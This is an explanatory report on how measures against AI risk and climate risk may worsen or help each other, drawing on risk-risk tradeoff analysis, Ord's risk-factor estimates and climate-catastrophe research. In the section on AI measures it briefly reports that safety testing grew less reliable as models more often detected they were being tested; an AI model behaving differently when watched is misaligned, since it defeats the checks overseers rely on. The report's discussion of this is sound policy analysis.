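# How measures against AI risk and climate risk may worsen each other

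## How a measure against one danger can raise another

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and climate change could both, at their worst, harm people everywhere for a very long time. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed many measures against each, meaning policies, technologies or practices intended to lower that risk. Some of these measures also affect the other risk. A government that invests heavily in data centres to keep a rival from overtaking it in AI may burn more gas to power them. A government that cools the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere may damage its relations with states whose signatures an AI treaty would need. Other measures lower both risks.

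### The two risks

In this report, AI risk covers loss of control, misuse and accidental war. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to do harm, for instance to break into computer networks or develop a biological weapon. An accidental war is one that no government set out to fight. AI could help to start one if a military system misread an event, or if AI sped up a crisis so much that officials had no time to calm it.

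Some of these dangers can arise without a faulty machine or a malicious user. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) consider what AI governance scholars call structural risks alongside misuse and accidents. Structural risks come from the way AI changes the world around it. In an arms race, for example, every system may work as its makers intended, and war may still become more likely.

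Some AI dangers are better documented than others. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use AI in their operations, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. For dangers that depend on future capabilities, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had to rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. It judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. Its evidence stops before December 2025 and is now dated. At that time, AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

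Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, as Security Management noted in *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite a well-known estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, who gives a one-in-ten chance that AI with the wrong goals will destroy humanity's long-term potential in the coming century. This estimate is Ord's considered judgement and is not based on a record of past cases.

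Climate risk is better quantified than AI risk. Part of it is expected damage, the probability-weighted average of harm over all possible outcomes. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) projected warming of 2.8 °C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6 °C if countries keep their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). UNEP now considers it unavoidable that warming will pass 1.5 °C, the stricter goal of the Paris Agreement, because even on the lowest path that later returns to 1.5 °C, warming first peaks at about 1.7–1.8 °C, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). That path requires a 45% cut in emissions by 2035, but current pledges would deliver only 11–15%.

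Emissions have roughly levelled off. In *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, the Global Carbon Project projects a 0.4% fall in fossil carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions for the year and attributes part of the fall to the energy shock from the conflict in Iran. Total CO2 emissions, including those from deforestation and other land use, still rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

Climate researchers also study the less likely extremes. Allan, Arias and colleagues, in the *Summary for Policymakers* of a 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), could not rule out ice-sheet collapse, abrupt changes in ocean circulation, or warming well above the range they thought very likely. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) give a best estimate of 3 °C of eventual warming for each doubling of the CO2 concentration, but put the chance of more than 4.5 °C at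 18%. Harm can also grow much faster than temperature. Kemp and colleagues cite a study of the four largest maize-producing regions in which the yearly chance of production losses above 10% rises from 7% at 2 °C of warming to 86% at 4 °C. They count 3 °C or more by 2100 as extreme climate change, and UNEP's projection for current policies is only just below 3 °C.

So a person weighing a measure's effect on climate against its effect on AI risk has a rough probability distribution for climate and widely differing expert opinions for AI risk.

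### Side effects, and the case of the airbag

*Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) compares regulators with doctors, whose treatments heal but sometimes injure. One of its examples is the car airbag. Regulators required airbags to prevent deaths in crashes, but early airbags could kill children and small adults. Death in a crash is the target risk, meaning the risk that people adopt a measure to lower. Death from an airbag is a countervailing risk, meaning one that the measure raises as a side effect.

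Wiener took his figures from the US road-safety regulator. By 1997, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, or about 79 people saved for each death. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, or about five people saved for each death. A single total for the whole car would have concealed how much worse the passenger-side ratio was. Engineers could make the bags less forceful, which would kill fewer children but also save fewer adults. Or they could develop a "smart" airbag that protects both groups better. Wiener calls this kind of option "risk-superior".

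Side effects can also be welcome. A co-benefit is a reduction in some other risk that a measure also brings about, as when cutting greenhouse gases cleans the air. Wiener, Felgenhauer and Borsuk (2025), in *Multi-Risk Governance of Solar Radiation Modification*, suggest as a working hypothesis that every climate policy has side effects, whether harmful or beneficial. Sea walls keep out storm surges but may disturb marine life. Air conditioning protects people from heat, but the electricity it uses can add to emissions.

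Countervailing risks do not in themselves justify doing nothing. Wiener thought the previous three decades of risk regulation had almost certainly done more good than harm. A countervailing risk may be small compared with the reduction in the target risk. If it is large, it may be sensible to redesign the measure in a way that still addresses the original danger.

### Three ways the dangers connect

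AI and climate change can worsen each other without any measure against either, so people can easily blame a policy for harm that would have happened without it. Three kinds of link therefore need separate names.

The airbag illustrates a *side effect of a measure*. The same thing happens when a measure to lower AI risk raises climate risk, or the reverse.

In a *direct effect*, one danger increases the other. Kemp and colleagues argue that climate change could directly trigger other catastrophic risks, such as international conflict. Governments in a conflict might then let inadequately tested AI systems make military decisions. Researchers call such a condition a risk factor, meaning that it makes another kind of catastrophe more likely without being that catastrophe itself. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's standard example is a war between great powers, which humanity might well survive but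 which could push the combatants towards weapons of mass destruction.

A *shared cause* raises both dangers, even if neither affects the other. Rivalry between great powers is the most important candidate. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that a perceived AI arms race between states could discourage safety precautions, obstruct international coordination on AI and other issues, and draw resources away from other pressing problems. Climate agreements depend on such coordination. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's position paper makes the mechanism plausible but does not measure its strength.

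The remedy depends on how the two risks are linked. If a measure against one has a harmful side effect on the other, people can redesign it, offset the harm with another measure, or give it up. If one danger directly worsens the other, the case for action is usually stronger. For example, if a warmer world is more violent, cutting emissions also lowers AI risk a little, which is a co-benefit. If the two risks share a cause, such as rivalry, giving up a measure against either one achieves nothing, because the rivalry continues.

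A real case can involve more than one kind of link. For example, when a government restricts chip exports to reduce AI risk, it may deepen an existing rivalry. Only the added hostility is then a side effect of the restriction.

### Where AI's electricity use belongs

Data centres use a great deal of electricity, some of it generated from fossil fuels. Companies run most data centres to sell services, and would do so even if nobody worried about AI risk. The resulting emissions are therefore a direct effect of the growth of AI. They count as a side effect of a measure against AI risk only to the extent that the measure changes them.

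Wiener makes the same point about workers who strip asbestos from buildings. The work is dangerous, but its full danger is not the countervailing risk of the clean-up policy. The workers would have faced some danger in other jobs, and only the difference counts. For AI the sum is:

side effect on emissions = emissions with the measure − emissions without it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's data centres would emit 100 million tonnes of CO2 a year without government intervention, and 120 million under a policy of outpacing a rival. The policy adds 20 million tonnes. A pause in AI development that cut emissions to 70 million tonnes would have a climate co-benefit of 30 million, at least until developers moved the work to a country without the restriction, which is known as leakage. An audit that needed a few extra test runs would hardly change emissions.

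A policy's side effect on emissions is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what emissions would have been without it. A single data centre can serve both commercial and strategic purposes, so it may be unclear whether it would have been built anyway. Estimates therefore depend heavily on what the analyst assumes would have happened without the policy.

### The main measures on each side

Measures against AI risk mostly concern frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) and compute (the chips and electricity needed to train and run them). An AI slowdown is a pause, a cap or a deliberate delay in building more capable frontier systems. Audits and safety tests check models and the companies that make them. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but most such efforts were voluntary,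 and testing had become less reliable because models more often detected that they were being tested. Chip controls restrict who may buy advanced chips or the machines that make them.

Supporters of staying ahead of rivals hope that the most capable AI will belong to whoever will handle it best. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite the AI Now Institute, a research group, which says Americans often justify "beating" China by assuming that the United States would build better values into its systems. If the race also leads developers to skimp on safety, this measure, unlike the others, may raise the risk it is meant to reduce, even apart from its emissions.

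On the climate side, emission cuts and clean power address the cause of warming, and adaptation helps societies withstand it. Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification, would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight. The table shows how each measure is supposed to work and how it might affect the other risk. The effects in the last column are only possible, and some would be welcome. Some are also much more likely than others.

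| Measure | Intended effect on its target risk | Possible effect on the other risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI slowdown | More time to make frontier AI safe | Lower electricity demand; later arrival of AI tools for climate work |
| Audits and safety tests | Discovery of dangerous behaviour before release | Very little |
| Chip controls | Fewer actors able to build frontier AI | Disputes over clean-energy materials; weaker climate diplomacy |
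| Staying ahead of rivals | Leadership by a developer or state that claims to be more careful | More data centres, and more gas to power them |
| Emission cuts | Less warming | Fewer climate-related conflicts; dearer fossil power for data centres |
| Clean power | Less CO2 from each unit of electricity | More electricity available for building frontier AI |
| Adaptation | Less harm from a given amount of warming | Steadier governments, with less reason to fight |
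| Solar geoengineering | Lower temperatures within a short time | Conflict over who controls the global temperature |

### From tonnes of CO2 to degrees

A side effect in tonnes means little until someone turns it into warming. Allan and colleagues supply the conversion: each 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 raises the global surface temperature by about 0.45 °C. They give a likely range of 0.27 °C to 0.63 °C, where "likely" in the IPCC's usage means a probability of at least 66%. The relationship is close to a straight line, so the calculation is a simple multiplication:

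warming in °C ≈ 0.00045 × billions of tonnes of CO2

A measure that added 100 million tonnes of CO2 a year for ten years would add one billion tonnes, causing about 0.00045 °C of warming, with a likely range of 0.00027 °C to 0.00063 °C. The world's CO2 emissions in 2026 cause about 0.02 °C of warming. Five years at that rate would cause a little under 0.1 °C, which agrees with UNEP's rule of thumb, reported in Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*, that every five years of emissions at current levels raise peak warming by around 0.1 °C.

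Lasting warming depends on total CO2 emissions, so a tonne emitted in 2027 adds about as much as a tonne emitted in 2040. If a policy only delays an emission cut, the harm to the climate therefore comes from the extra CO2 emitted during the delay.

The conversion has limits. It covers only CO2, so where data centres run on gas, methane leaks from wells and pipelines need a separate estimate. Allan and colleagues also found little evidence to support using it once the world removes more CO2 than it emits. It gives an average temperature, and damage can rise much more steeply than that average, as the maize figures suggest. The conversion needs particular care with solar geoengineering, which would hold temperatures down but leave the CO2 in the atmosphere. It would then describe warming that the particles mask and that would return quickly if the spraying stopped.

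## How risk-risk tradeoff analysis works

Risk-risk tradeoff analysis is a way of judging whether a measure lowers overall risk when its side effects are included. Jonathan Wiener, whose airbag figures appear above, developed it with John Graham in their 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk*. The book's cases range from drinking water and lead recycling to climate policy. Most concern dangers that have already hurt people, so analysts can study past harm. They have no past loss of control over AI to study, so they must rely much more on judgement when they apply the method to AI and climate.

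### From a target risk to a better measure

For example, chlorine kills the microbes in public drinking water, but it may also cause some cancers. Suppose a city considers using less of it.

The analyst first names the target risk, which is the risk the measure is meant to reduce, and describes the measure exactly. *Practical Paths to Risk-Risk Analysis of Solar Radiation Modification* (2025), which applies the method to solar geoengineering, makes this description the first of its four steps. If the description is vague, the analyst can't work out the measure's side effects. For example, "slow down AI" could mean a six-month pause in the largest training runs or a permanent cap on computing power, and these would affect electricity demand very differently.

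The next step is to list the side effects, both good and bad. Wiener and colleagues sort the effects of climate policies into four categories: good and bad effects on the target risk, and good and bad effects on other risks. For the city, the most important side effect is an increase in water-borne disease, which is a bad effect on another risk. *Practical Paths* also counts the chance that a measure will achieve less than expected.

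The money a measure costs is listed separately from its countervailing risks. Wiener compares spending decisions with triage, in which a hospital with too few doctors decides whom to treat first. Side effects are different, because a drug would still injure some patients if it were free and unlimited. Likewise, if an AI policy leads companies to burn more gas, the emissions are a countervailing risk. If a donor gives to an AI safety group and has nothing left for a climate group, the climate group's loss is an opportunity cost. A larger budget would make up for the lost donation but would not remove the emissions.

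The analyst then estimates how likely and how severe each effect is, when it would come, whom it would hit, and how uncertain these estimates are. The analyst counts only the change that the measure causes, as with the asbestos workers.

The analyst then weighs the risks against each other. In the book's chapter on drinking water, Susan Putnam and Wiener concluded that the extra disease from using less chlorine would probably outweigh the cancers prevented, according to *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's 1996 review of the book. Counting deaths may not be enough to compare risks. Wiener cites research in which people preferred death by sudden injury to death by cancer by a factor of about two, even when the two were equally likely. He also argues that no risk is acceptable or unacceptable on its own. A patient may accept very dangerous surgery for a brain tumour but refuse a headache cure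 that causes even mild nausea.

For the choice itself, Wiener gives a simple rule. Pick the option with the largest value of

net reduction in risk = fall in the target risk − rise in countervailing risks

Some invented numbers show how this differs from more familiar advice. All figures are deaths per year.

| Option | Prevented deaths from the target risk | Deaths from side effects | Net deaths prevented |
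|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| D | 70 | 80 | −10 |

Following the doctors' maxim "first, do no harm" leads to option A, under which 25 people die each year whom option B would have saved. Someone who looks only at the target risk chooses D, which kills more people than it saves. The political scientist Charles Lindblom came close to recommending this approach in 1959. He thought each agency should leave many side effects out of its analysis and trust other agencies to defend the interests it had neglected. Wiener replies that many people have no agency to defend them. Requiring that an option do more good than harm excludes D but doesn't determine which of the other three to choose, whereas Wiener's rule leads to B.

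The last step is to look for a risk-superior option not yet in the table, one that would prevent as many deaths as D with as few side effects as A.

### Who bears the side effect

Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks by whether the new risk is of the same type as the old one and whether it falls on the same people.

| | Same population | Different population |
|---|---|---|
| Same type of risk | Risk offset: a smallpox vaccine gives some people smallpox | Risk transfer: recycling lead batteries exposes smelter workers and their neighbours to lead |
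| Different type of risk | Risk substitution: less chlorine in the water means fewer cancers but more infections | Risk transformation: fuel-economy rules reduce pollution but lead to smaller cars, which protect people less in a crash |

The categories in the table can overlap. In their 2002 law-review article *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, Rascoff and Revesz point out that the people who breathe exhaust fumes and the people who ride in cars are largely the same. The categories are even harder to separate for AI and climate risk. Both an AI catastrophe and climate change could harm everyone, but climate change does more harm in hot and poor countries and to later generations. If a rich country burns more gas to stay ahead in AI, the tradeoff is partly a substitution and partly a transformation, because the country exchanges one type of risk for another and also moves part of the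 burden to people who had no say in the decision.

Offsets are easy to miss in a study of AI and climate because they occur within one of the two risks. If an AI slowdown in one country drives developers to another with weaker safety rules, the slowdown reduces AI risk less than intended. An analyst who counts the full reduction in AI risk and subtracts only the climate side effects will overstate the net benefit.

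### The risk protection frontier

Economists use a curve, the production possibility frontier, to show the combinations of two goods that a society can produce with limited resources. Graham and Wiener adapted it to safety. On their risk protection frontier, one axis measures protection against the target risk and the other, protection against the countervailing risk. The curve joins the best combinations that a society can achieve with its current knowledge and resources.

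Moving along the curve increases protection against one risk and reduces protection against the other. Engineers did this when they made airbags less forceful. A risk-superior measure, such as the "smart" airbag, shifts the whole curve outward, which allows more protection against both risks. A badly designed policy can also lie inside the curve, in which case people can improve on it without new technology and without losing protection against either risk. Some apparent conflicts between AI safety and climate protection may come from such policies.

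The history of surgery shows what a shift can achieve and how long it can take. In Britain in the mid-1800s, between 25% and 60% of civilian amputation patients died of infections caught in hospital. If surgeons operated less often, more patients would die of gangrene or severe fractures. In the 1860s the surgeon Joseph Lister developed antiseptics, and at one hospital he studied, the death rate from infection after amputation fell from 45% to 15%. Many London surgeons resisted the method for about twenty years because they were offended at the idea that their incisions did harm.

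Lister's antiseptics also damaged the patient's own tissue, so surgeons faced a new tradeoff between killing bacteria and sparing the wound. Lister spent two decades trying other compounds and ways of spraying them, and surgeons later turned to sterilising their instruments with heat. Wiener concludes that an innovation can ease a tradeoff, but that a new tradeoff will eventually appear. Developing the innovation also takes money and time, during which the original danger continues. A risk-superior measure that exists only as a proposal is therefore a weak reason to reject an imperfect measure that is ready now.

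### How much analysis is worth doing

Side effects have further effects, and an analyst could trace them forever. Wiener's rule is to do the amount of study that minimizes the sum of deliberation costs and error costs. Deliberation costs are the money and time spent studying and dealing with side effects, plus the harm the target risk does in the meantime. Error costs are the harm from side effects that nobody dealt with. More study raises deliberation costs and usually lowers error costs.

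*Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (Wiener 2020) applies the same thinking to each further "ripple" of a decision. An effect deserves study if knowing more about it could improve the decision by more than the study costs. A climate assessment of an AI safety audit would be a waste, because the audit hardly changes emissions. Solar geoengineering could affect the whole planet and relations between the most powerful states, so years of study may be worthwhile.

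The rule is hard to follow because analysts need a rough idea of a side effect's size to know whether it is worth studying. Regulators often deal with this by acting on what they know, watching the results and revising their regulations later. Wiener supports such adaptive regulation in general but makes an exception for catastrophes that could end civilisation, because they are too rare to learn from and there may be no one left afterwards to apply what was learned. The worst outcomes of AI and climate change therefore have to be analysed before they happen, when the evidence is poorest.

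### Why institutions overlook side effects

Wiener looks for an explanation in hospital care. Harvard researchers examined more than 30,000 patient records from New York State and found that medical care had caused an injury in 3.7% of hospital stays. In 72.3% of these injuries, the doctor made no error. Wiener thinks the main cause is fragmentation. For example, one specialist may prescribe a drug without hearing of an allergy that another specialist knows about.

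Governments divide their work in a similar way. An agency told to reduce one danger has little reason to look for harm in another agency's field. Specialisation does have advantages, since an expert in one danger can study it more deeply and cheaply. Esty puts much of the blame for the fragmentation on the US Congress, which writes the agencies' narrow mandates.

Politics makes the neglect of side effects worse. People who want protection from a danger often organise, while those who would suffer the side effects may be scattered, poor or unaware. Graham and Wiener call this "omitted voice". Esty gives the example of a well-organised community that campaigns against a waste incinerator, which may then be built in a community with less influence. Mental shortcuts also distort attention. The Exxon Valdez oil spill caused great anger, but the steady damage to air quality from burning coal causes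 much less.

These pressures all affect how governments deal with AI and climate. Different ministries and treaties cover the two subjects, and many of the people extra emissions would harm live abroad or are not yet born. Graham and Wiener's main advice was to "treat the whole patient". Esty found this too abstract to be useful and preferred Judge Stephen Breyer's idea of a small group of White House experts with authority over several agencies. Such a group might notice that an AI policy raises domestic emissions, but it would still answer to the voters of one country.

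Experts, like ministries, are divided by field. In 2019 Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), attended a conference on asteroid defense, where people treated him as an expert on nuclear weapons. Soon afterwards, at a UN conference on nuclear weapons, people treated him as an expert on asteroids. Baum tells the story in GCRI's *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions*.

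### Nuclear explosives against asteroids

A nuclear explosion might deflect an asteroid that is heading for Earth. *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* (Baum, 2019) examines whether a programme to prepare for this would lower or raise overall risk. The target risk is an asteroid collision, and the countervailing risk is nuclear war or other violent conflict. Because both could be global catastrophes, the study is the closest precedent for weighing AI risk against climate risk.

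Baum has to estimate the size of each risk and how much a nuclear deflection programme would change it. The asteroid risk is easier to estimate. In a summary for GCRI, he describes it as perhaps the best quantified of all global catastrophic risks, although the effects of a large collision on human societies remain very uncertain. The programme's benefit comes only from preventing collisions that other deflection methods could not. Those methods are less controversial, and if space agencies use them where they can, nuclear explosives may be necessary only for the largest asteroids and those discovered very late. Collisions with such asteroids are rare but extremely destructive.

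On the conflict side, Baum considers whether the programme would hinder nuclear disarmament and whether it would make the violent use of nuclear weapons more likely. He could not reliably quantify either effect, and it is uncertain whether the programme would raise or lower the risk from war. Nuclear weapons may deter major wars, or they may mainly make wars worse when they occur. If deterrence dominates, a programme that keeps some warheads could reduce the risk from war.

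Baum therefore reached no definite conclusion about whether nuclear deflection would increase or decrease overall risk. He thinks it would tend to increase it, but he has low confidence in that judgement and describes the paper as a first attempt, so it is only weak evidence against nuclear deflection. The study is more useful for showing why such comparisons can be hard to settle. Better asteroid data would not have settled this one, because the main uncertainty was about how states behave. The same could easily happen with AI and climate. An analyst may calculate the CO2 from a policy to within a few million tonnes and still be unable to tell whether the policy makes an AI catastrophe more or less likely.

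In a 2021 follow-up paper, Baum made some progress by dividing the conflict side into smaller questions. He argued that a clash with disarmament would matter only in future decades, if the world has far fewer nuclear weapons than it does now. A nuclear deflection mission might also break treaties, such as the Outer Space Treaty, and weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He used a multi-criteria framework for these effects, which lets a decision-maker consider them alongside the risks from asteroids and nuclear attacks.

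The follow-up also identified a risk-superior measure, which is for astronomers to warn armed forces and political leaders of incoming objects. These warnings can help protect people from the impact. They can also lower the risk of accidental war, because a military might mistake an asteroid's explosion for an attack and strike back at an innocent country. Baum found seven past events that could have set off such a mistake, including an explosion over the Bering Sea in 2018 that released 173 kilotons of energy. The advice to give warnings holds whether nuclear deflection raises or lowers the risk of war.

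AI and climate are harder to analyze than an asteroid threat in one respect, because companies and governments respond to each other's plans. A state may build AI faster because its rival has, and a government may cut emissions less because it expects a technology to cool the planet later. An analysis of AI and climate has to include such responses on both sides.

### Neglected co-benefits

Rascoff and Revesz accept that regulators should look at side effects, but object that supporters of the method had looked almost entirely for harmful ones, which biased the results against regulation. They give many examples of welcome side effects. For example, a stricter US limit on carbon monoxide in car exhaust reduced air pollution, as intended, and also deaths from accidents and suicides involving the gas.

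They trace the bias to the method's history. It gained influence during two periods of hostility to regulation in the United States, after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 and after Republicans won the congressional elections of 1994. In 1992 the White House budget office suspended its review of a rule on more than 600 workplace air contaminants, reasoning that the cost to employers could reduce workers' incomes and so damage their health. The office backed down after protests in the Senate. Wiener would not count this as a countervailing risk, since it concerns the cost of the rule, which he compares with triage.

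Graham and Wiener argued that co-benefits were less common than countervailing risks. In their account, organised groups persuade regulators to shift risks onto people absent from the debate, and no similar force produces co-benefits. Rascoff and Revesz answer that this could at most explain cases where the harm moves to a different population (transfers and transformations). It does not show that offsets and substitutions outnumber co-benefits.

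Leaving out co-benefits can change the choice. Suppose option C in the table above also prevents 20 deaths a year from some other cause. Its net effect rises from 20 to 40 deaths prevented, and it overtakes option B. In his 2020 essay, Wiener says that he and Graham had always wanted analysts to count both harmful and beneficial side effects, and Rascoff and Revesz acknowledge that the pair at least discussed co-benefits when other supporters did not. So the two camps now agree in principle that both should be counted. Rascoff and Revesz's warning still applies to anyone who starts out suspecting that a measure backfires, because that person will naturally find more harms than benefits.

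### The case for precaution

Some people would rather not weigh the two sides when the danger is grave. They appeal to the precautionary principle, which Sunstein (2003) sums up as "better safe than sorry." Under this principle, people should be cautious until something is shown to be safe, even without unambiguous evidence of harm.

Wiener objects that this considers only the danger of doing too little. A regulator who deliberately assumes the worst about a target risk will choose stronger measures, which can have worse side effects. He quotes the scholar Howard Margolis, who complains that people believe the flimsiest evidence about the target risk but demand hard proof of any side effect. The argument continued for years, and Hansen and Tickner replied to Graham and Wiener in *Putting risk-risk tradeoffs in perspective* (2008).

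Wiener concedes that precaution makes most sense where a mistake would be irreversible. He writes that the case for acting before the evidence is complete is strongest for extreme existential risks, those that could end civilisation or all life. Even then, he wants analysts to check whether the precaution could cause a different catastrophe. For example, caution might favour pausing AI because it could escape control, but it might also count against a pause that would delay tools for limiting warming. The precautionary principle can't settle the choice until someone compares the two dangers, which is the purpose of risk-risk tradeoff analysis.

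### The dispute over solar geoengineering

In 2025, critics said that risk-risk analysis favours solar geoengineering. One complaint is that analysts compare a warming world with geoengineering to one without it. If they leave out alternatives such as faster emission cuts, geoengineering looks like the only option. Another is that analysts can put numbers on temperature and rainfall but not on a war over who controls the climate, so readers pay less attention to the risk of war.

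Critics also object to unequal assumptions about politics. An analyst may assume that governments would run geoengineering competently for decades, but that the same governments will keep failing to cut emissions. These assumptions bias the comparison in favor of geoengineering.

Borsuk, Felgenhauer and Wiener replied to such critics in *Risk-Risk Analysis and SRM* (2026). SRM is another name for solar geoengineering. They say a proper analysis compares many options, including deeper emission cuts, removal of CO2 from the air, adaptation, and combinations of these. It also includes international conflict and governance failures, even when they can't be measured. To those who want the public to decide, they answer that a public debate needs a systematic list of who might suffer, since otherwise the loudest voices may dominate. They also deny that studying geoengineering means endorsing it,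 because a government could deploy it whether or not anyone had studied the risks.

The reply shows that the method need not have the faults its critics describe, but it cannot show that any particular analysis avoids them. *Practical Paths*, for example, sets out a broad framework but initially compares one specified use of geoengineering with a scenario without it. This comparison is a reasonable starting point but a poor basis for deciding whether to go ahead.

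A deeper disagreement concerns the worst case. Wiener's rule favours the option with the best expected result, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability, while a "maximin" rule favours the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one policy will certainly cause 100 units of harm, and another has a 99% chance of causing 20 units and a 1% chance of causing 1,000. Wiener's rule favours the second policy because it causes 29.8 units on average, but maximin favours the first because 1,000 units is worse than 100.

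For solar geoengineering, the worst case might be a termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if the cooling stopped while greenhouse gas levels were still high. Someone who follows maximin could reject geoengineering for that reason alone, even if a shock were very unlikely. Borsuk and colleagues answer that their framework does not prescribe a decision rule and that people can combine it with precautionary or justice-based reasoning. This is a fair defence, but it leaves the hardest choice open, because two people could agree on every estimate and still disagree about what to do. Maximin also gives no clear answer if extreme warming without geoengineering could be as bad as a termination shock.

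### Tests for a fair analysis

A reader can apply the following tests to any claim that a measure against AI risk worsens climate risk, or the reverse.

- The analyst compares the measure with realistic alternatives as well as with doing nothing. A study of an AI pause should also consider stricter safety tests without a pause.
- The search for co-benefits is as thorough as the search for harms.
- Both sides face the same standard of evidence. Anyone who relies on expert opinion for the chance of an AI catastrophe should not dismiss expert opinion about the chance of a conflict over geoengineering.
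- Governments and companies are equally competent, or equally incompetent, on both sides of the comparison.
- The analysis identifies who gains and who loses, including people abroad and future generations.
- Effects that nobody can measure stay in the comparison. The analyst can at least calculate how large such an effect would have to be to reverse the result. Option B in the table prevents 35 more deaths than it causes, so an unmeasured side effect would have to kill more than 35 people a year to make it harmful on balance. If nobody can tell whether the effect is that large, the verdict should stay open, as Baum's did.
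- The analyst reports whether the choice changes under a worst-case rule.
- Before anyone gives up a measure because of its side effects, someone has tried to redesign it.

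## How catastrophic risks are modelled when one affects another

Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% and the chance of a climate catastrophe at 2%. Adding them gives 12%, which is slightly too high for the chance of at least one catastrophe, even if the two risks are independent, because the sum double-counts the futures in which both occur. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 0.90 × 0.98, or 88.2%, which leaves an 11.8% chance of at least one.

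An error of 0.2 percentage points hardly matters when the estimates are this rough. A bigger problem is that adding the risks assumes the 10% depends only on AI. If droughts and heatwaves leave governments too busy or too hostile to agree on rules for AI, then climate change causes part of the 10%, and a policy that affects the climate will change both numbers. An analyst who studies each risk separately will miss climate change's contribution to AI risk.

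### Ord's risk factors

Toby Ord measures a risk factor by how much the total existential risk would fall if the factor vanished. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or some other permanent loss, and he puts the total probability of one over the next century at about one in six. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he guessed that ruling out war between great powers would remove about a tenth of that total, or one chance in 60. This can be compared directly with the risk from an asteroid, which is far smaller by his estimates.

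Ord guessed that climate change indirectly adds 0.1 to 1 percentage points to existential risk, somewhat more than the 0.1% he gives it as a direct cause. He was thinking mainly of the strain from climate change taking up dedicated people's time and governments' limited willingness to cooperate. He also suggested that moderate warming might raise the largest risks, such as AI and engineered pandemics, by about a tenth. With his figures for those two risks (10% and about 3%), that comes to roughly 1.2 percentage points, a little above the top of his range. Ord called these numbers a sketch and asked others to challenge them.

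Risk factors overlap, so the shares of existential risk attributed to them need not add up to 100%. If climate change is dangerous partly because it makes war more likely, stabilising the climate would reduce risk less if war had already been abolished. Ord also warned that the concept of a risk factor could become an excuse for people to keep doing what they already liked, because almost everything people value, including better schools, probably lowers existential risk a little.

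Ord doubts scenarios in which two disasters strike together, because two independent events with a one-in-100 chance each coincide only once in 10,000 times. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from a natural pandemic at one in 10,000. If extreme climate change had a one-in-20 chance of happening and would make that catastrophe ten times as likely, the interaction would add only about 0.0045 percentage points to total existential risk. If the same climate change instead raised AI risk from 10% to 11%, it would add 0.05 points, about eleven times as much. On Ord's numbers, climate change therefore adds most of its indirect risk by slightly worsening a danger that is already large.

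### Crises that feed each other

A risk factor's size measures how much is at stake, but to stop the harm a government would also need to know how it spreads. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues proposed a research programme on this with four parts: the long-term behaviour of an extremely warm Earth, how climate change could cause mass illness and death, the fragility of societies, and an "integrated catastrophe assessment" that would combine all this with other global dangers.

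The central idea of Kemp and colleagues is the risk cascade, a chain in which one harm sets off others. For example, a bad harvest raises food prices, governments ban food exports to protect their own people, and the bans raise prices elsewhere. Human responses such as these bans are therefore part of the risk. Kemp and colleagues also describe latent risks, which lie dormant until conditions change. A country might cope with poor harvests in peacetime, but the same harvests could prevent it from recovering after a nuclear war. They compare the worst cases with the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when failures spread across countries and reinforced one another.

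Parts of such a chain can be measured. With medium-high emissions and population growth, about two billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C by around 2070, compared with 30 million now. Kemp and colleagues mapped these hot zones together with fragile states, the capitals of nuclear powers, and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs. The overlap between the hot zones and fragile states is striking, but the fragility index describes states as they are today, and the map does not show how likely any of them is to collapse. Kemp and colleagues expect only rough guides to probability from expert surveys, diagrams of causes, and economic models that researchers could adapt from studies of past crises.

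Baum (2024) argues in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk* that high uncertainty is a reason to take climate catastrophe more seriously. A global catastrophe is an event whose severity passes some threshold. The wider the spread of possible severities, the more likely it is that some of them exceed that threshold. In an invented example, severity follows a bell curve with an average of 2, and the threshold is 10. Increasing the standard deviation from 2 to 4, with the average unchanged, raises the chance of passing the threshold from about 0.003% to 2.3%.

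Baum thinks Ord's definition leans the other way. Ord could not see how heat stress would destroy humanity's potential even at 20 °C of warming, since people could still live on some coasts and at high altitudes. Baum replies that collapse is possible even if survival is too. This reads Ord very literally, since Ord does assign a probability to existential catastrophe from climate change. Baum's general point holds, but it shows only that the risk deserves attention, not how large it is.

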